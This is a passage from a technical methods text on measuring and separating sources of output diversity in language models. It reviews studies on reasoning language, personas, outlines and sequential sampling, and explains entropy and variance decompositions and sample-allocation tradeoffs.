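Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is part of the context for the answer. The main experiments in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* changed the language of the reasoning without changing the request. The researchers began the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" in one of 15 languages, then added a sentence that returned the model to English, so that all the answers they compared were in English.

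Each prompt was sampled 15 times at temperature 0.6, with the model reasoning either in the same language every time or in a different language each time. The table gives the numbers of distinct answers to NoveltyBench prompts, converted from percentages.

| Model | English only | One other language, average | Best single language | One sample per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
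| Qwen3-14B | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 7.8 |

This experiment includes the control that the random-word test lacks, in which each language is used alone for 15 repeated draws. For Qwen3-8B, the 15 single-language conditions average 5.3 distinct answers. Mixing languages yields 2.3 more distinct answers than English alone. About one of these therefore comes from using languages that give more varied answers even when repeated, and the rest comes from combining languages.

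Mixing languages didn't always beat the best single language. On open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind*, one language did better than the mixture for both Qwen3-14B and the DeepSeek model. But this comparison favors the single language, because the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results. Someone who doesn't know which language will work best is safer with a mixture.

The researchers suggest that reasoning in different languages takes place in different regions of the model's internal representations. They averaged the model's hidden states for each language and measured how far each average was from the English one. Languages farther from English by this measure gave more distinct answers, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88.

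The variety could also arise because a model controls its reasoning less well in languages it knows less well. The quality scores support this explanation for the DeepSeek model, whose average quality fell from 95.8 out of 100 in English to 90.7 in Tagalog, the language with the most distinct answers. They support it less for Qwen3-8B, whose answers varied most in Hebrew, where quality fell only from 96.8 to 95.5. Both explanations could be partly right.

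The low default temperature also makes English output look less varied than it would at temperature 1. Even so, the mixture of languages at temperature 1 was about as diverse as English at temperature 2. Mixing languages helped more as the number of samples grew. In a test with up to 200 samples and about 100 languages, new answers kept appearing for longer in the mixture than in any of the four single languages tested.

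### Personas

A *persona* is a short description of a person that the investigator adds to the context. In creative tasks, personas are used to elicit different ideas, though they can also simulate a population. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested sets of personas with Gemma 4 31B. They drew some sets at random from an existing collection and selected others so that the personas were as far apart as possible in an embedding space. They also had a model repeatedly rewrite personas to make them less like the existing ones, a method they called evolution.

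| Task and measure | No persona | Random personas | Evolved personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended queries: average similarity (lower is more diverse) | 0.946 | 0.864 | 0.798 |
| Open-ended queries: Vendi score | 1.39 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| Unusual uses for objects: spread of ideas | 1.42 | 1.54 | 2.53 |

On the open-ended queries, answers from different personas were farther apart on average than answers from the same persona, by 0.068 for random personas and 0.126 for evolved ones. Changing the persona therefore added variation beyond that of repeated sampling.

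Random personas didn't help on every task. When the model had to list ten nouns with meanings as different as possible, the score was 89.13 without personas and 89.15 with random ones. The confidence interval around the second figure extends more than a point in each direction, so the experiment found no effect. Personas may add little here because the request already calls for as much variety as possible.

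Sets of more widely separated personas tended to produce more varied answers, but the relationship is uncertain. Across 14 sets, the correlation was 0.55 for the open-ended queries and 0.40 for the object task, where the 90% confidence interval includes zero.

On the object task, a single fixed instruction to be creative increased diversity more than any set of personas did. Moon and colleagues report that adding evolved personas to this instruction raised the spread of ideas by 18.6%, to 6.11. The instruction alone must therefore have scored about 5.15, twice as much as evolved personas without it. The ideas from the combination were rated less useful than those from the plain request, at 3.38 compared with 4.30. A single well-chosen context can increase diversity more than a set of varied ones, which is another reason to include repeated contexts as a control.

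The source of the new ideas is harder to identify. If the persona repairs boats, the prompt nearly supplies the idea of using a tin can to bail out water. Answers may also use vocabulary from their personas, which would move their embeddings further apart even if the underlying idea stayed the same.

### Outlines that specify the answer

Zhang, Xin and Zhong first had the model write 20 outlines in a single call, each with four to six keywords for tone, format, perspective and focus. They told it that any two outlines could share at most one keyword. The model then wrote one answer from each outline.

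In a second version, the model named four dimensions on which answers could vary and eight possible values for each. Software then chose 20 of the 4,096 possible combinations so that they differed from each other on as many dimensions as possible. The table shows the number of distinct answers in 20 outputs on NoveltyBench prompts, alongside the results for string seeds and for *verbalized sampling*, in which the model lists several candidate answers and a probability for each.

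| Model | Plain resampling | String seed | Verbalized sampling | Keyword combinations | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 15.25 | 4.74 | 9.76 | 16.46 | 16.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.87 | 11.18 | 11.55 | 17.41 | 18.04 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 14.48 | 9.77 | 9.69 | 15.13 | 15.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.96 | 6.03 | 11.01 | 13.21 | 13.85 |

Outlines gave the most distinct answers of these five methods for every model, though the gain over plain resampling was only 0.17 for DeepSeek. The change was larger when a model judge rated the difference between two answers on a ten-point scale. For Qwen3-4B, the average rating rose from 2.44 to 5.00.

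To check that the outlines were responsible for the diversity of the answers, the researchers forced the keyword combinations to share values on more and more dimensions. Diversity fell linearly as the combinations became more alike. This is good evidence that the answers follow the outlines, but the variety may come from the outlines themselves rather than from the model.

A request for the single best first phone for a teenager shows how this can happen. With the plain request, GPT-5-mini recommended a Google Pixel 7a in all 20 outputs. With an outline that specified an outdoor coach's perspective and a focus on trail use, it recommended a rugged phone with a thermal camera. With one that specified a parent's perspective and a focus on parental controls, it recommended an iPhone SE. The outlines kept the words of the request but changed what a good answer would be. Each recommendation is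 a reasonable answer to a narrower question, one about a teenager who hikes and the other about a parent who wants control.

Another example shows that rewording the same answer can raise the count. The task was to give one popular name for a baby boy in Papua New Guinea. The classifier sorted the 20 plain outputs into only two classes, although the published examples include John, Michael, David and Paul. With outlines or keyword combinations, it found 18 to 20 classes, but one of those examples gives John again, in a more casual tone. These outputs may also have contained more names, but the class counts can't show how many.

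Zhang, Xin and Zhong found that quality stayed about the same or improved. Their judge rated coherence, relevance and overall quality, so a fluent answer with invented facts could still score well. One answer about names, written for an outline with an "authoritative" tone, cites a provincial census sample to support the name Johan. The judge did not separately check whether such a source exists.

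An investigator can reduce this problem by scoring only what the request asks for, such as the model of phone or the name. The investigator can also show people only the contexts and have them guess the answers. If most people can guess a rugged phone from "outdoor coach, trail use", the variety was already in the context. If they can't guess the answers but the answers still vary reliably with the context, the language model has contributed more of the variety.

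### Earlier answers in the context

A model's own earlier answers are the most specific context of all, because they show it exactly what to avoid. This is how regeneration works in NoveltyBench, and it is also what happens when a model writes a list. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared three methods. In parallel sampling, every answer comes from the same context $c$:

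$$y_k \sim p(\cdot \mid c)$$

In iterative sampling, the model receives its earlier answers with each new request. In enumeration, it writes several answers in one output. In both cases, the context for answer $k$ includes all the answers before it:

$$y_k \sim p(\cdot \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

The researchers used grade-school mathematics problems, each of which has one correct answer but several possible solutions. They tested five Qwen3 models and measured the share of calculation steps in each set that were distinct. This share ranged from 31% to 48% under parallel sampling, from 56% to 64% with enumeration, and from 56% to 80% with iteration.

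The enumeration result is hard to compare with the others because the researchers didn't tell the models how many solutions to write. The enumerated sets contained between 2.3 and 3.9 usable solutions on average, while almost all the other sets contained more than four. Like distinct-n, this measure favors smaller sets, because two solutions with identical steps score 50% and five with identical steps score 20%. Iteration produced nearly full sets of five, so its higher scores are better evidence of new solutions.

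Accuracy usually fell only slightly, but Qwen3-14B's, for example, dropped from 94% with parallel sampling to 73% with iteration. After giving the most natural solution, a model may have to use one it handles less well.

Answers in a sequence can't be used to estimate how often a model gives each answer. The invented model from earlier sections has four metaphors for time and uses the river in 80% of its answers. If someone asks it for four different metaphors in one conversation and it never repeats itself, each metaphor has a share of 25%, and the effective number is 4 instead of 2.05. Another thousand conversations like this would give the same shares, because the instruction not to repeat an answer determines them.

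Sequential answers can be more varied than they should be. Eight rolls of a fair 20-sided die give about 6.7 different results on average, and all eight differ only about 20% of the time. The eight people in NoveltyBench gave seven different numbers for this prompt, with 20 appearing twice. A model that has to give a different number each time will produce eight different numbers, which is more diverse but a worse imitation of a die. The comparison with people is also uneven, because each person gave one answer, while the model could see seven of its own answers before giving the last.

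Verbalized sampling raises the same problem, because the model writes its candidates one after another. The probabilities it lists are also generated text and may not match the frequencies from repeated sampling. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) introduced the method as a way to "mitigate mode collapse and unlock LLM diversity". But in the comparison by Zhang, Xin and Zhong, it reduced the number of distinct answers for three of the four models and left Qwen3-4B almost unchanged.

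The same experiments contain some evidence in the method's favor. On the NoveltyBench prompts where GPT-5-mini's count fell from 15.25 to 9.76, the judge's rating of how much the answers differed rose slightly, from 2.88 to 3.10. The rating rose for all four models on poetry prompts but fell for three of them on debate topics. The method's value seems to depend on the task and on how diversity is measured.

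The lower scores may also depend on how the 20 answers were collected. Zhang, Xin and Zhong don't give the prompt they used or the number of candidates per call. Four calls that each list the same five metaphors would give 20 answers in only five classes, while a single call for 20 metaphors might give 20 classes. Both procedures count as verbalized sampling, so the lower scores don't refute the original claim for every version of the method.

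To measure frequencies with any of these sequential methods, an investigator has to treat each whole conversation or list as one draw and collect many of them. For example, an investigator who collects 50 lists of five metaphors might report that a river appears in 48 of the lists and comes first in 40. The sample size for both figures is 50 lists, not 250 metaphors.

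## Separating variation due to sampling from variation due to context

Suppose an investigator asks a model to name a fruit, half the time after a conversation about orchards and half the time after one about beaches. Half of the pooled answers are apple and half are mango. The model may be equally likely to give either fruit after both conversations, or it may nearly always answer apple after the orchards and mango after the beaches. The pooled answers look the same in both cases, so the investigator can distinguish them only by sampling repeatedly from each context.

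### Dividing the entropy

Let $X$ be the request, $Z$ the part of the context that varies and $Y$ the class of the output. Zhang, Xin and Zhong use a standard identity from information theory to divide the entropy of the outputs:

$$H(Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X, Z) + I(Y; Z \mid X)$$

The left side is the *pooled diversity*, the entropy of the outputs from all contexts together. $H(Y \mid X, Z)$ is the *within-context diversity*, the entropy of the outputs from each context, averaged over contexts. The last term, the mutual information, is the *between-context diversity*, which measures how much knowing the context helps predict the output.

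Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit. The table shows the split for the two versions of the fruit example.

| Apple after orchards | Apple after beaches | Pooled | Within contexts | Between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bit | 0.53 bit |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

In the top row, each context has an entropy of $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$ bit, and the remaining 0.53 bit comes from the difference between the contexts. In the bottom row, the context makes no difference, so all of the diversity comes from sampling.

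Because the entropies add, the effective numbers multiply. In the top row, the answers within a typical context are as diverse as 1.38 equally likely fruits, and the difference between contexts multiplies this by 1.45, giving the pooled effective number of 2.

The split depends on how often each context occurs. If nine conversations in ten were about orchards, the pooled answers would be 82% apple, with an entropy of 0.68 bit. The within-context part would still be 0.47 bit, but the between-context part would fall from 53% of the total to 31% (0.21 bit), even though the model had not changed. A share of variation "due to context" is therefore meaningful only for a particular model, set of contexts and set of context weights.

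The number of contexts also limits the between-context diversity, which can't exceed the entropy of the contexts. Two equally likely contexts can account for at most 1 bit, and ten for at most 3.3 bits.

### Too few draws per context

Entropy calculated from a small sample is usually too low, and this error exaggerates the effect of context. In the bottom row of the table, both fruits are equally likely in every context. If an investigator samples many such contexts twice each, half of the pairs will contain the same fruit twice, with an apparent entropy of zero, and the other half will contain one of each, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average within-context entropy is therefore estimated as 0.5 bit instead of 1. The pooled entropy is still close to 1 bit, so half of the diversity wrongly seems to come from context. Ten draws per context reduce this false effect to about 0.08 bit.

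With a single draw per context, the measured within-context entropy is always zero, so all of the diversity appears to come from context. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark that rewords test questions to see how much a model's performance changes, has this limitation because it runs each rewording only once. Its appendix therefore describes the share of variance due to prompts as an upper bound.

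An investigator can measure how large the error is in a particular experiment by randomly reassigning the outputs to contexts, recalculating the split, and repeating this many times. Any between-context diversity that remains after shuffling is an artifact of the small samples.

Comparing pairs of outputs avoids the problem. In the top row of the fruit table, two answers from the same context match 82% of the time, and two answers from different contexts match 18% of the time. In the bottom row, both rates are 50%. Estimates of these match rates are correct on average even with only two draws per context.

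Zhang, Xin and Zhong made a similar comparison using embedding distances, splitting 20 outputs among two, five or ten outlines. Outputs from different outlines were always farther apart on average than outputs from the same outline. The average distance between outputs from different outlines also grew with the number of outlines. They took this as a sign that more outlines expand the range of outputs, but an average over pairs shouldn't grow just because there are more pairs. The outlines may have differed more from each other when the model had to write more of them at once.

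### Dividing the variance of a score

Many studies give each output a number, such as a rating or a length, instead of sorting outputs into classes. Variance then takes the place of entropy:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(Y \mid Z)]}_{\text{within contexts}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid Z])}_{\text{between contexts}}$$

In an analysis of variance, the between-context part measures only differences in the average score. Suppose every story in one context is rated 3, while in another half are rated 1 and half 5. Both averages are 3, so the between-context variance is zero. The entropy split for the same ratings assigns 1 of 1.5 bits to context, because each rating occurs in only one context. An analysis of variance can therefore miss a context that makes outputs more varied without changing their average.

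The averages from different contexts also differ by chance. If the true share of river metaphors is 50% in every context and the investigator draws ten outputs from each, the observed shares will have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Some contexts will show 30% and others 70%. To estimate the real variance between contexts, the investigator subtracts the part that sampling would produce anyway:

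$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{context}} = s^2_{\text{means}} - \frac{s^2_{\text{sampling}}}{r}$$

Here $s^2_{\text{means}}$ is the variance of the context averages, $s^2_{\text{sampling}}$ is the average variance within contexts, and $r$ is the number of draws per context.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of correction in *p1* to study why automatic searches for a better system prompt succeed on only some tasks. They had a small Qwen3 model write 16 system prompts, then drew 128 responses to each request under each system prompt and marked them right or wrong. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output, the real differences between system prompts were larger than the sampling noise. On competition mathematics problems, these differences were smaller than the noise, and the search for a better prompt failed.

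Averaging over more requests reduced the differences between system prompts on both tasks, because a system prompt that helped with one problem could hurt with another. Similarly, a persona might make metaphors about time more varied but metaphors about language less varied, so an average over both topics could show no effect. Researchers should therefore separate variation due to sampling from variation due to context within each request before they average.

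### Models, prompts and repeats in one experiment

A *crossed* design tests every model on every prompt and repeats each combination. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* with 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worded a request for uses of a plastic bottle in ten ways and drew 100 responses to each wording from every model, or 12,000 in total. An automatic scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5.

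They analyzed the scores with a *mixed-effects model*, which treats each score as a sum of separate contributions:

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

$Y_{mpr}$ is the score of response $r$ from model $m$ to prompt $p$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $\alpha_m$ is the model's usual deviation from that average, and $\beta_p$ is the prompt's. The *interaction* $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ accounts for prompts that work unusually well or badly with a particular model. The remainder, $\epsilon_{mpr}$, is the variation between repeated responses. The table shows each contribution's share of the total variance.

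| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

(The 10.8% is what remains after subtracting the three published shares for the number of ideas.) Prompts had a large effect on how original the ideas were and a small effect on how many ideas a response contained. The small effect is unsurprising because none of the prompts asked for a particular number.

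For someone who uses only one model, the split should exclude differences between models and cover only the prompt, the interaction and repeated sampling. For an average model, changing the prompt then accounts for about 82% of the variance in originality, and repeated sampling for 18%. For the number of ideas, the shares are about 31% and 69%. A user who wants a longer list may therefore do as well by running the same prompt again as by trying another of the ten prompts.

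The interaction was large enough to change the ranking of models. Grok 4.1 was the most original model when told it was the most creative person on the planet, but it ranked as low as 11th with other prompts. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second with every prompt. An experiment with only one prompt would have been misleading about Grok, though fairly accurate about Gemini.

The 36.4% depends heavily on the choice of prompts, and Haase and colleagues picked all ten by hand. Four made only minor changes to the plain request, such as different phrasing, formatting or order, or added spelling errors. These produced about the same originality as the plain request. The higher scores came from three prompts that encouraged unusual ideas: the creative persona, a list of fields to think across, and a warning against generic answers. If all ten prompts had been minor variations, the prompt's share would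 have been much smaller.

The published 95% confidence interval, 35.8% to 37.1%, doesn't include this uncertainty. The researchers calculated it by resampling responses to the same ten prompts, so it covers only the uncertainty from sampling responses to those ten. If the prompts were a random sample from a larger, normally distributed population, the variance between prompts could plausibly be from half to more than three times the estimate. All the prompts also concerned one object, so the experiment can't show whether the shares would be similar for a brick or a short story.

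Repeated sampling probably affects individual ideas more than the 10.6% suggests, because the originality score is an average over the roughly 48 ideas in a response, which cancels out much of the variation between them. Originality also differs from diversity, since two responses with the same score can contain entirely different ideas. Dividing the diversity of the ideas themselves into sampling and context components would require sorting the ideas into classes and using the entropy identity.

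### Wording and sampling as sources of error

In survey research with language models, variation from either source is usually a nuisance. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from an international survey of values, on topics such as national pride and the importance of God. They wanted to know whether differences between models were large enough to interpret. They measured three standard deviations for each question:

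- $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, across ten repeats of one prompt with different random seeds;
- $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, across 30 system prompts with different tones and descriptions of the respondent;
- $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, across the average answers of the models.

They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

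The noise was larger than the typical difference between models (a ratio above 1) for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that could be scored.

That count is probably too high, because the published formula adds standard deviations, and for independent sources only the variances add. If $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ are each 0.6 times $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, the formula gives a ratio of 1.2, whereas adding the variances and taking the square root gives 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad describe their formula as a conservative upper bound on the noise, but an upper bound makes it easier for a combination to exceed the threshold.

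The measurements also don't cleanly separate the effect of wording from that of sampling. For open models, the researchers varied the wording at temperature 0 and the seed at temperature 1, so the two figures come from different decoding settings. For GPT-4o, they drew one answer per system prompt at the provider's default temperature, so $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ includes sampling noise that $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ already covers. They also varied the seed with only one system prompt, although a model's consistency across seeds may depend on the prompt.

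Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ of zero for every question, but the researchers ran it at deterministic settings, so this is not evidence that its answers are stable at ordinary settings. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, it still answered differently under 25 of 29 alternative system prompts than under the reference prompt, a difference that repeating the reference prompt would not have revealed.

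In other work, wording has had almost no effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested several models on multiple-choice exam questions, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Prompt-related terms made up 2.7% of the variance. Comparing this figure with the 36.4% from Haase and colleagues doesn't show how much less sensitive exams are to prompts than creative tasks. Messing's wordings had to keep the task and answer format the same, while some of the plastic-bottle prompts asked for a different kind of answer. Messing's figure is also a share of the uncertainty in an average over many questions, while the 36.4% is a share of the variation between single responses.

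### The transmission score

Zhang, Xin and Zhong wanted to know how much of the variety in a set of outlines carries over to the answers. They define a *transmission score*:

$$T = \frac{I(Y; Z \mid X)}{H(Z \mid X)}$$

The score is the between-context diversity divided by the diversity of the outlines, $Z$. A score of 0 means that the answers don't depend on the outlines, and a score of 1 means that a reader could work out the outline from the answer.

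In this analysis, $Y$ is the exact text of an answer, not an output class, so changes in tone and wording count as much as changes in ideas. No text is likely to appear twice, which rules out counting frequencies. The researchers used the token probabilities of the open model Qwen3-4B instead:

1. They split 20 outlines at random into two sets of ten, one for evaluation and one for estimation.
2. For each evaluation outline, they took the answer that the model had written from it and calculated the answer's probability given that outline. These probabilities give the within-context entropy.
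3. They calculated the probability of the same answer given each of the ten estimation outlines and averaged the results. This average stands in for the answer's probability when the outline is unknown, and gives the pooled entropy.
4. They subtracted the within-context entropy from the pooled entropy and divided by the entropy of the outlines.

For an answer $y$ and the estimation outlines $z_1$ to $z_{10}$, the average in the third step is

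$$\hat{p}(y \mid X) = \frac{p(y \mid X, z_1) + p(y \mid X, z_2) + \dots + p(y \mid X, z_{10})}{10}$$

The table shows some of the results, with entropies in bits per token.

| Prompts | Source of variety | Pooled entropy | Between-context part | Transmission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | Outlines | 2.88 | 1.43 | 0.507 |
| NoveltyBench | Keyword combinations | 2.92 | 1.36 | 0.476 |
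| NoveltyBench | Random strings | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.006 |
| *Artificial Hivemind* queries | Outlines | 2.98 | 1.74 | 0.552 |
| *Artificial Hivemind* queries | Random strings | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | Outlines | 3.86 | 0.94 | 0.243 |
| Poetry | Random strings | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The random strings from the string-seed method had almost no effect on the answers. Outlines had a strong effect, though it was weaker on poems, where more of the variety came from sampling.

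The researchers also compared these entropies with that of the plain prompt. Answers from a single fixed outline had a lower entropy than answers to the plain prompt, and answers from varied outlines had a higher one. An outline therefore narrows the model's choice of words, but different outlines narrow it in different directions, and the combined answers end up more varied. (Whether they include anything that the plain prompt would never produce is a separate question.)

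The score of about 0.5 is much less reliable than the ranking of the methods. Zhang, Xin and Zhong give the score a range of 0 to 1 because answers can't contain more information about an outline than the outline does. That limit applies to the total number of bits, but their estimate divides the numerator by the length of the answer and the denominator by the length of the outline, so the limit no longer holds.

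Suppose an outline has 20 tokens and 40 bits of entropy, or 2 bits per token. If the whole outline can be recovered from a 200-token answer, the answer contains 40 bits of information about the outline, or 0.2 bits per token. The score is then 0.1, even though no information about the outline is lost. If a five-token answer contains half of the outline's information, it contains 20 bits, or 4 bits per token, and the score is 2.

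Converting the published scores back to totals shows a larger error. On NoveltyBench, the score for outlines is 0.507 per token. If an answer is ten times as long as its outline, the ratio of total bits is about 5, so the answer would contain five times as much information about the outline as the outline itself has. This ratio cannot exceed 1, but it does for any answer more than about twice as long as its outline. The researchers asked for answers of around 200 words, and the outlines were only a few keywords long, so most answers were probably much longer than that.

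The likely cause is that ten outlines are too few to estimate the pooled entropy. An answer written for an outdoor coach's outline may be extremely improbable under ten outlines about parents, prices and battery life. Averaging its probability over those ten then badly underestimates its probability across all possible outlines, which include others about the outdoors. As a result, the estimates of the pooled entropy and the between-context part are both too high.

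Zhang, Xin and Zhong acknowledge a bias in this direction and show that doubling the number of estimation outlines roughly halves it. But their approximation works only when an answer has similar probabilities under different outlines, and small differences in probability per token multiply into very large ones over 200 words. Their method also assumes that the outlines are independent draws, but the model wrote them together and had to make them different, so the estimation outlines are unlike the outline used to write each answer.

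The near-zero scores for random strings don't have this problem. If the string hardly affects the probability of an answer, any ten strings give nearly the same average, and the estimate is accurate. So there is good evidence that outlines influence the text far more than random strings do, but no good evidence that half of an outline's variety reaches the answer. Drawing several answers from each outline and sorting them into classes would give a between-context figure that is easier to interpret.

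### One output per prompt

Drawing repeatedly from every context is expensive, and many existing datasets contain only one output per prompt. The conditional Vendi score of Jalali and colleagues is meant for such data. It needs two tables of similarities, $K_Y$ for the outputs and $K_Z$ for the prompts that produced them. Multiplying the tables entry by entry, written $K_Y \odot K_Z$, gives a pair a high value only if both the outputs and the prompts are similar. With $H$ as the entropy of a table's eigenvalues after division by the number of outputs $n$, the score is

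$$\text{Conditional-Vendi} = \exp\left[H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_Y \odot K_Z\right) - H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_Z\right)\right]$$

The ordinary Vendi score is the product of this score and a second one, which measures how strongly the outputs depend on the prompts:

$$\text{Vendi} = \text{Conditional-Vendi} \times \text{Information-Vendi}$$

If similarity is always 0 or 1, this reduces to the entropy identity. For the fruit example with 90% apple in one context and 10% in the other, a large sample gives $1.38 \times 1.45 = 2$, the same effective numbers as before.

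With one output per prompt, the score uses similar prompts in place of repeated samples. If a request for a story about a lost dog and one about a missing puppy lead to very different stories, the score counts most of that difference as the model's own variation. It doesn't distinguish a model that writes different stories for the same prompt from one that always writes one story for "dog" and another for "puppy".

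The conditional score therefore depends on the measured similarity of the prompts. For the same two completely unrelated outputs, the score is 2 if the prompts have a similarity of 1, 1.45 if the similarity is 0.8, and 1 if it is 0. A score of 2 is the highest possible for two outputs, and a score of 1 indicates no variation by the model. Changing the embedding model for the prompts, or the formula that turns distances into similarities, can also change the score even when the outputs stay the same. Jalali and colleagues list the dependence on good embeddings as a limitation.

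Their experiments show that the conditional score can work as intended. They had an image generator draw up to ten kinds of animals. When the prompts asked only for "an animal", both the ordinary and the conditional scores rose with the number of kinds. When the prompts named the animals, the ordinary score still rose, but the conditional score rose only slightly. They also generated 20,000 short stories with Llama 2 at each of four temperatures. Temperature affects only sampling, so the conditional score should rise with it. It did, but only by 9%, from 45.4 at temperature 0.4 to 49.6 at temperature 1.3.

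Measuring diversity with one output per prompt can require many samples. In tests with image generators, the conditional score was still changing at 25,000 samples, the most that the researchers could process. A version that keeps only the largest eigenvalues and a version based on order-2 entropy both stabilized by about 15,000. If you can choose how to collect the data, a few dozen contexts with several draws each would separate the two sources of variation more directly.

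### Dividing a fixed number of draws

An investigator who can afford 100 outputs has to choose between more contexts and more draws from each. If the goal is to estimate an average score over a large population of contexts, with $m$ contexts and $r$ draws from each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{context}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{mr}$$

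The total number of draws, $mr$, is fixed, so the sampling term is the same however the investigator divides them. Only more contexts can reduce the context term. The table assumes a context variance of 4 and a sampling variance of 1. Its last column shows the standard error of the estimated context variance, also assuming normal distributions.

| Contexts | Draws from each | Variance of the mean | Error in the estimated context variance |
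|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.41 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | no estimate possible |

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a related measure and concludes that one response per prompt is best, provided that new prompts require no extra resources. This is right for estimating an average, but an experiment that compares variation due to context with variation due to sampling needs at least two responses from each context, because the two can't be separated with only one.

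Two draws per context aren't always best either. If the context variance is only 0.1 and the sampling variance is 4, ten contexts with ten draws each give an estimate of the context variance with an error of about 0.24, compared with 0.58 for fifty contexts with two draws each. Small differences between contexts are hard to detect without enough draws to average out the noise. Measuring the repertoire of each context takes many more draws, because two outputs provide almost no information about rare answers.

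A small pilot experiment can show which case applies. Messing recommends testing every combination of the factors likely to matter, then using the estimated variances to project the error of larger designs. In the test with exam questions, this approach led to using new questions first and new wordings only once the questions ran out. Asking each question three times in the same words, on the same budget, gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. For a safety benchmark scored by model judges, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with 120 times the original cost would have cut it by only another 5%.

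The calculation changes if the investigator cares only about a fixed list of contexts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the formula for sampling from a finite set, in which the variance due to differences between items reaches zero once the sample includes every item. A company that uses 20 system prompts and tests all 20 has no uncertainty from the choice of contexts, only sampling noise, which it can reduce by drawing more outputs from each prompt.

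The order of the calls matters too. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, warns that changes in a model over time can look like random noise. They can also look like an effect of context. If all the orchard conversations run on Monday and all the beach conversations on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight, the difference between the days will appear as between-context diversity. Running the contexts in random order prevents this, and recording the time of each call lets the investigator check for a change.

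## Testing whether context selects existing outputs or adds new ones

Suppose a model answers a plain request for a metaphor for time 50 times and never uses a clock. When the context tells it to answer as a watchmaker, half of its metaphors use one. The persona may have raised the low probability that a clock already had under the plain request, or it may have supplied the idea. Splitting the entropy shows that the persona matters, but the split looks the same in both cases.

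### A difference of degree

The two explanations aren't strictly separate. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that without truncation a model gives every finite text a positive probability. In that sense, a persona can never add a new output. The practical distinction is between answers that were probable enough to be seen under the plain request and answers that weren't.

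Deciding whether a context adds an output or only selects it requires a probability threshold. Wu and colleagues, who study reasoning problems, count a problem as accessible to a model if the probability of a correct answer exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The same rule works for output classes. If clocks have a probability of 0.1% under the plain request, the persona counts as adding them at a threshold of 1%, but as only selecting them at a threshold of 0.01%. The threshold should depend on how the outputs will be used. Someone who will read ten answers can treat a probability of 0.1% as zero, but someone generating a million training examples can't.

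Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to exactly zero. If top-p or min-p removes the token "clock" under the plain request, a persona can raise its probability enough to pass the cutoff. The decoder can then produce an output it couldn't before, though the model's own probabilities may have changed only a little. Investigators should therefore say whether they mean the distribution before or after truncation.

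### Scoring the answer under the plain request

With access to token probabilities, an investigator doesn't have to wait for a clock to appear. The model generates an answer $y$ with the persona $c$ in the context. The investigator then gives the model the plain request $x$ followed by the same answer, and reads off the probability of each answer token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer under the plain request, and the comparison is a ratio:

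$$R = \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Both probabilities belong in the results, because a ratio of 500 could mean a rise from 0.1% to 50% or from one in a billion to one in two million. Only the first would matter to most users.

The logarithm of $R$ is a sum over tokens, so it also shows where in the answer the persona had its effect. If nearly all of the sum comes from the word "clock", the persona changed the comparison, but if the sum is spread over the whole answer, the persona may mostly have changed the style.

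The two calculations must use the same chat template and decoding settings, normally temperature 1 without truncation. Models that reason before they answer are harder to score, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

### From one wording to a class

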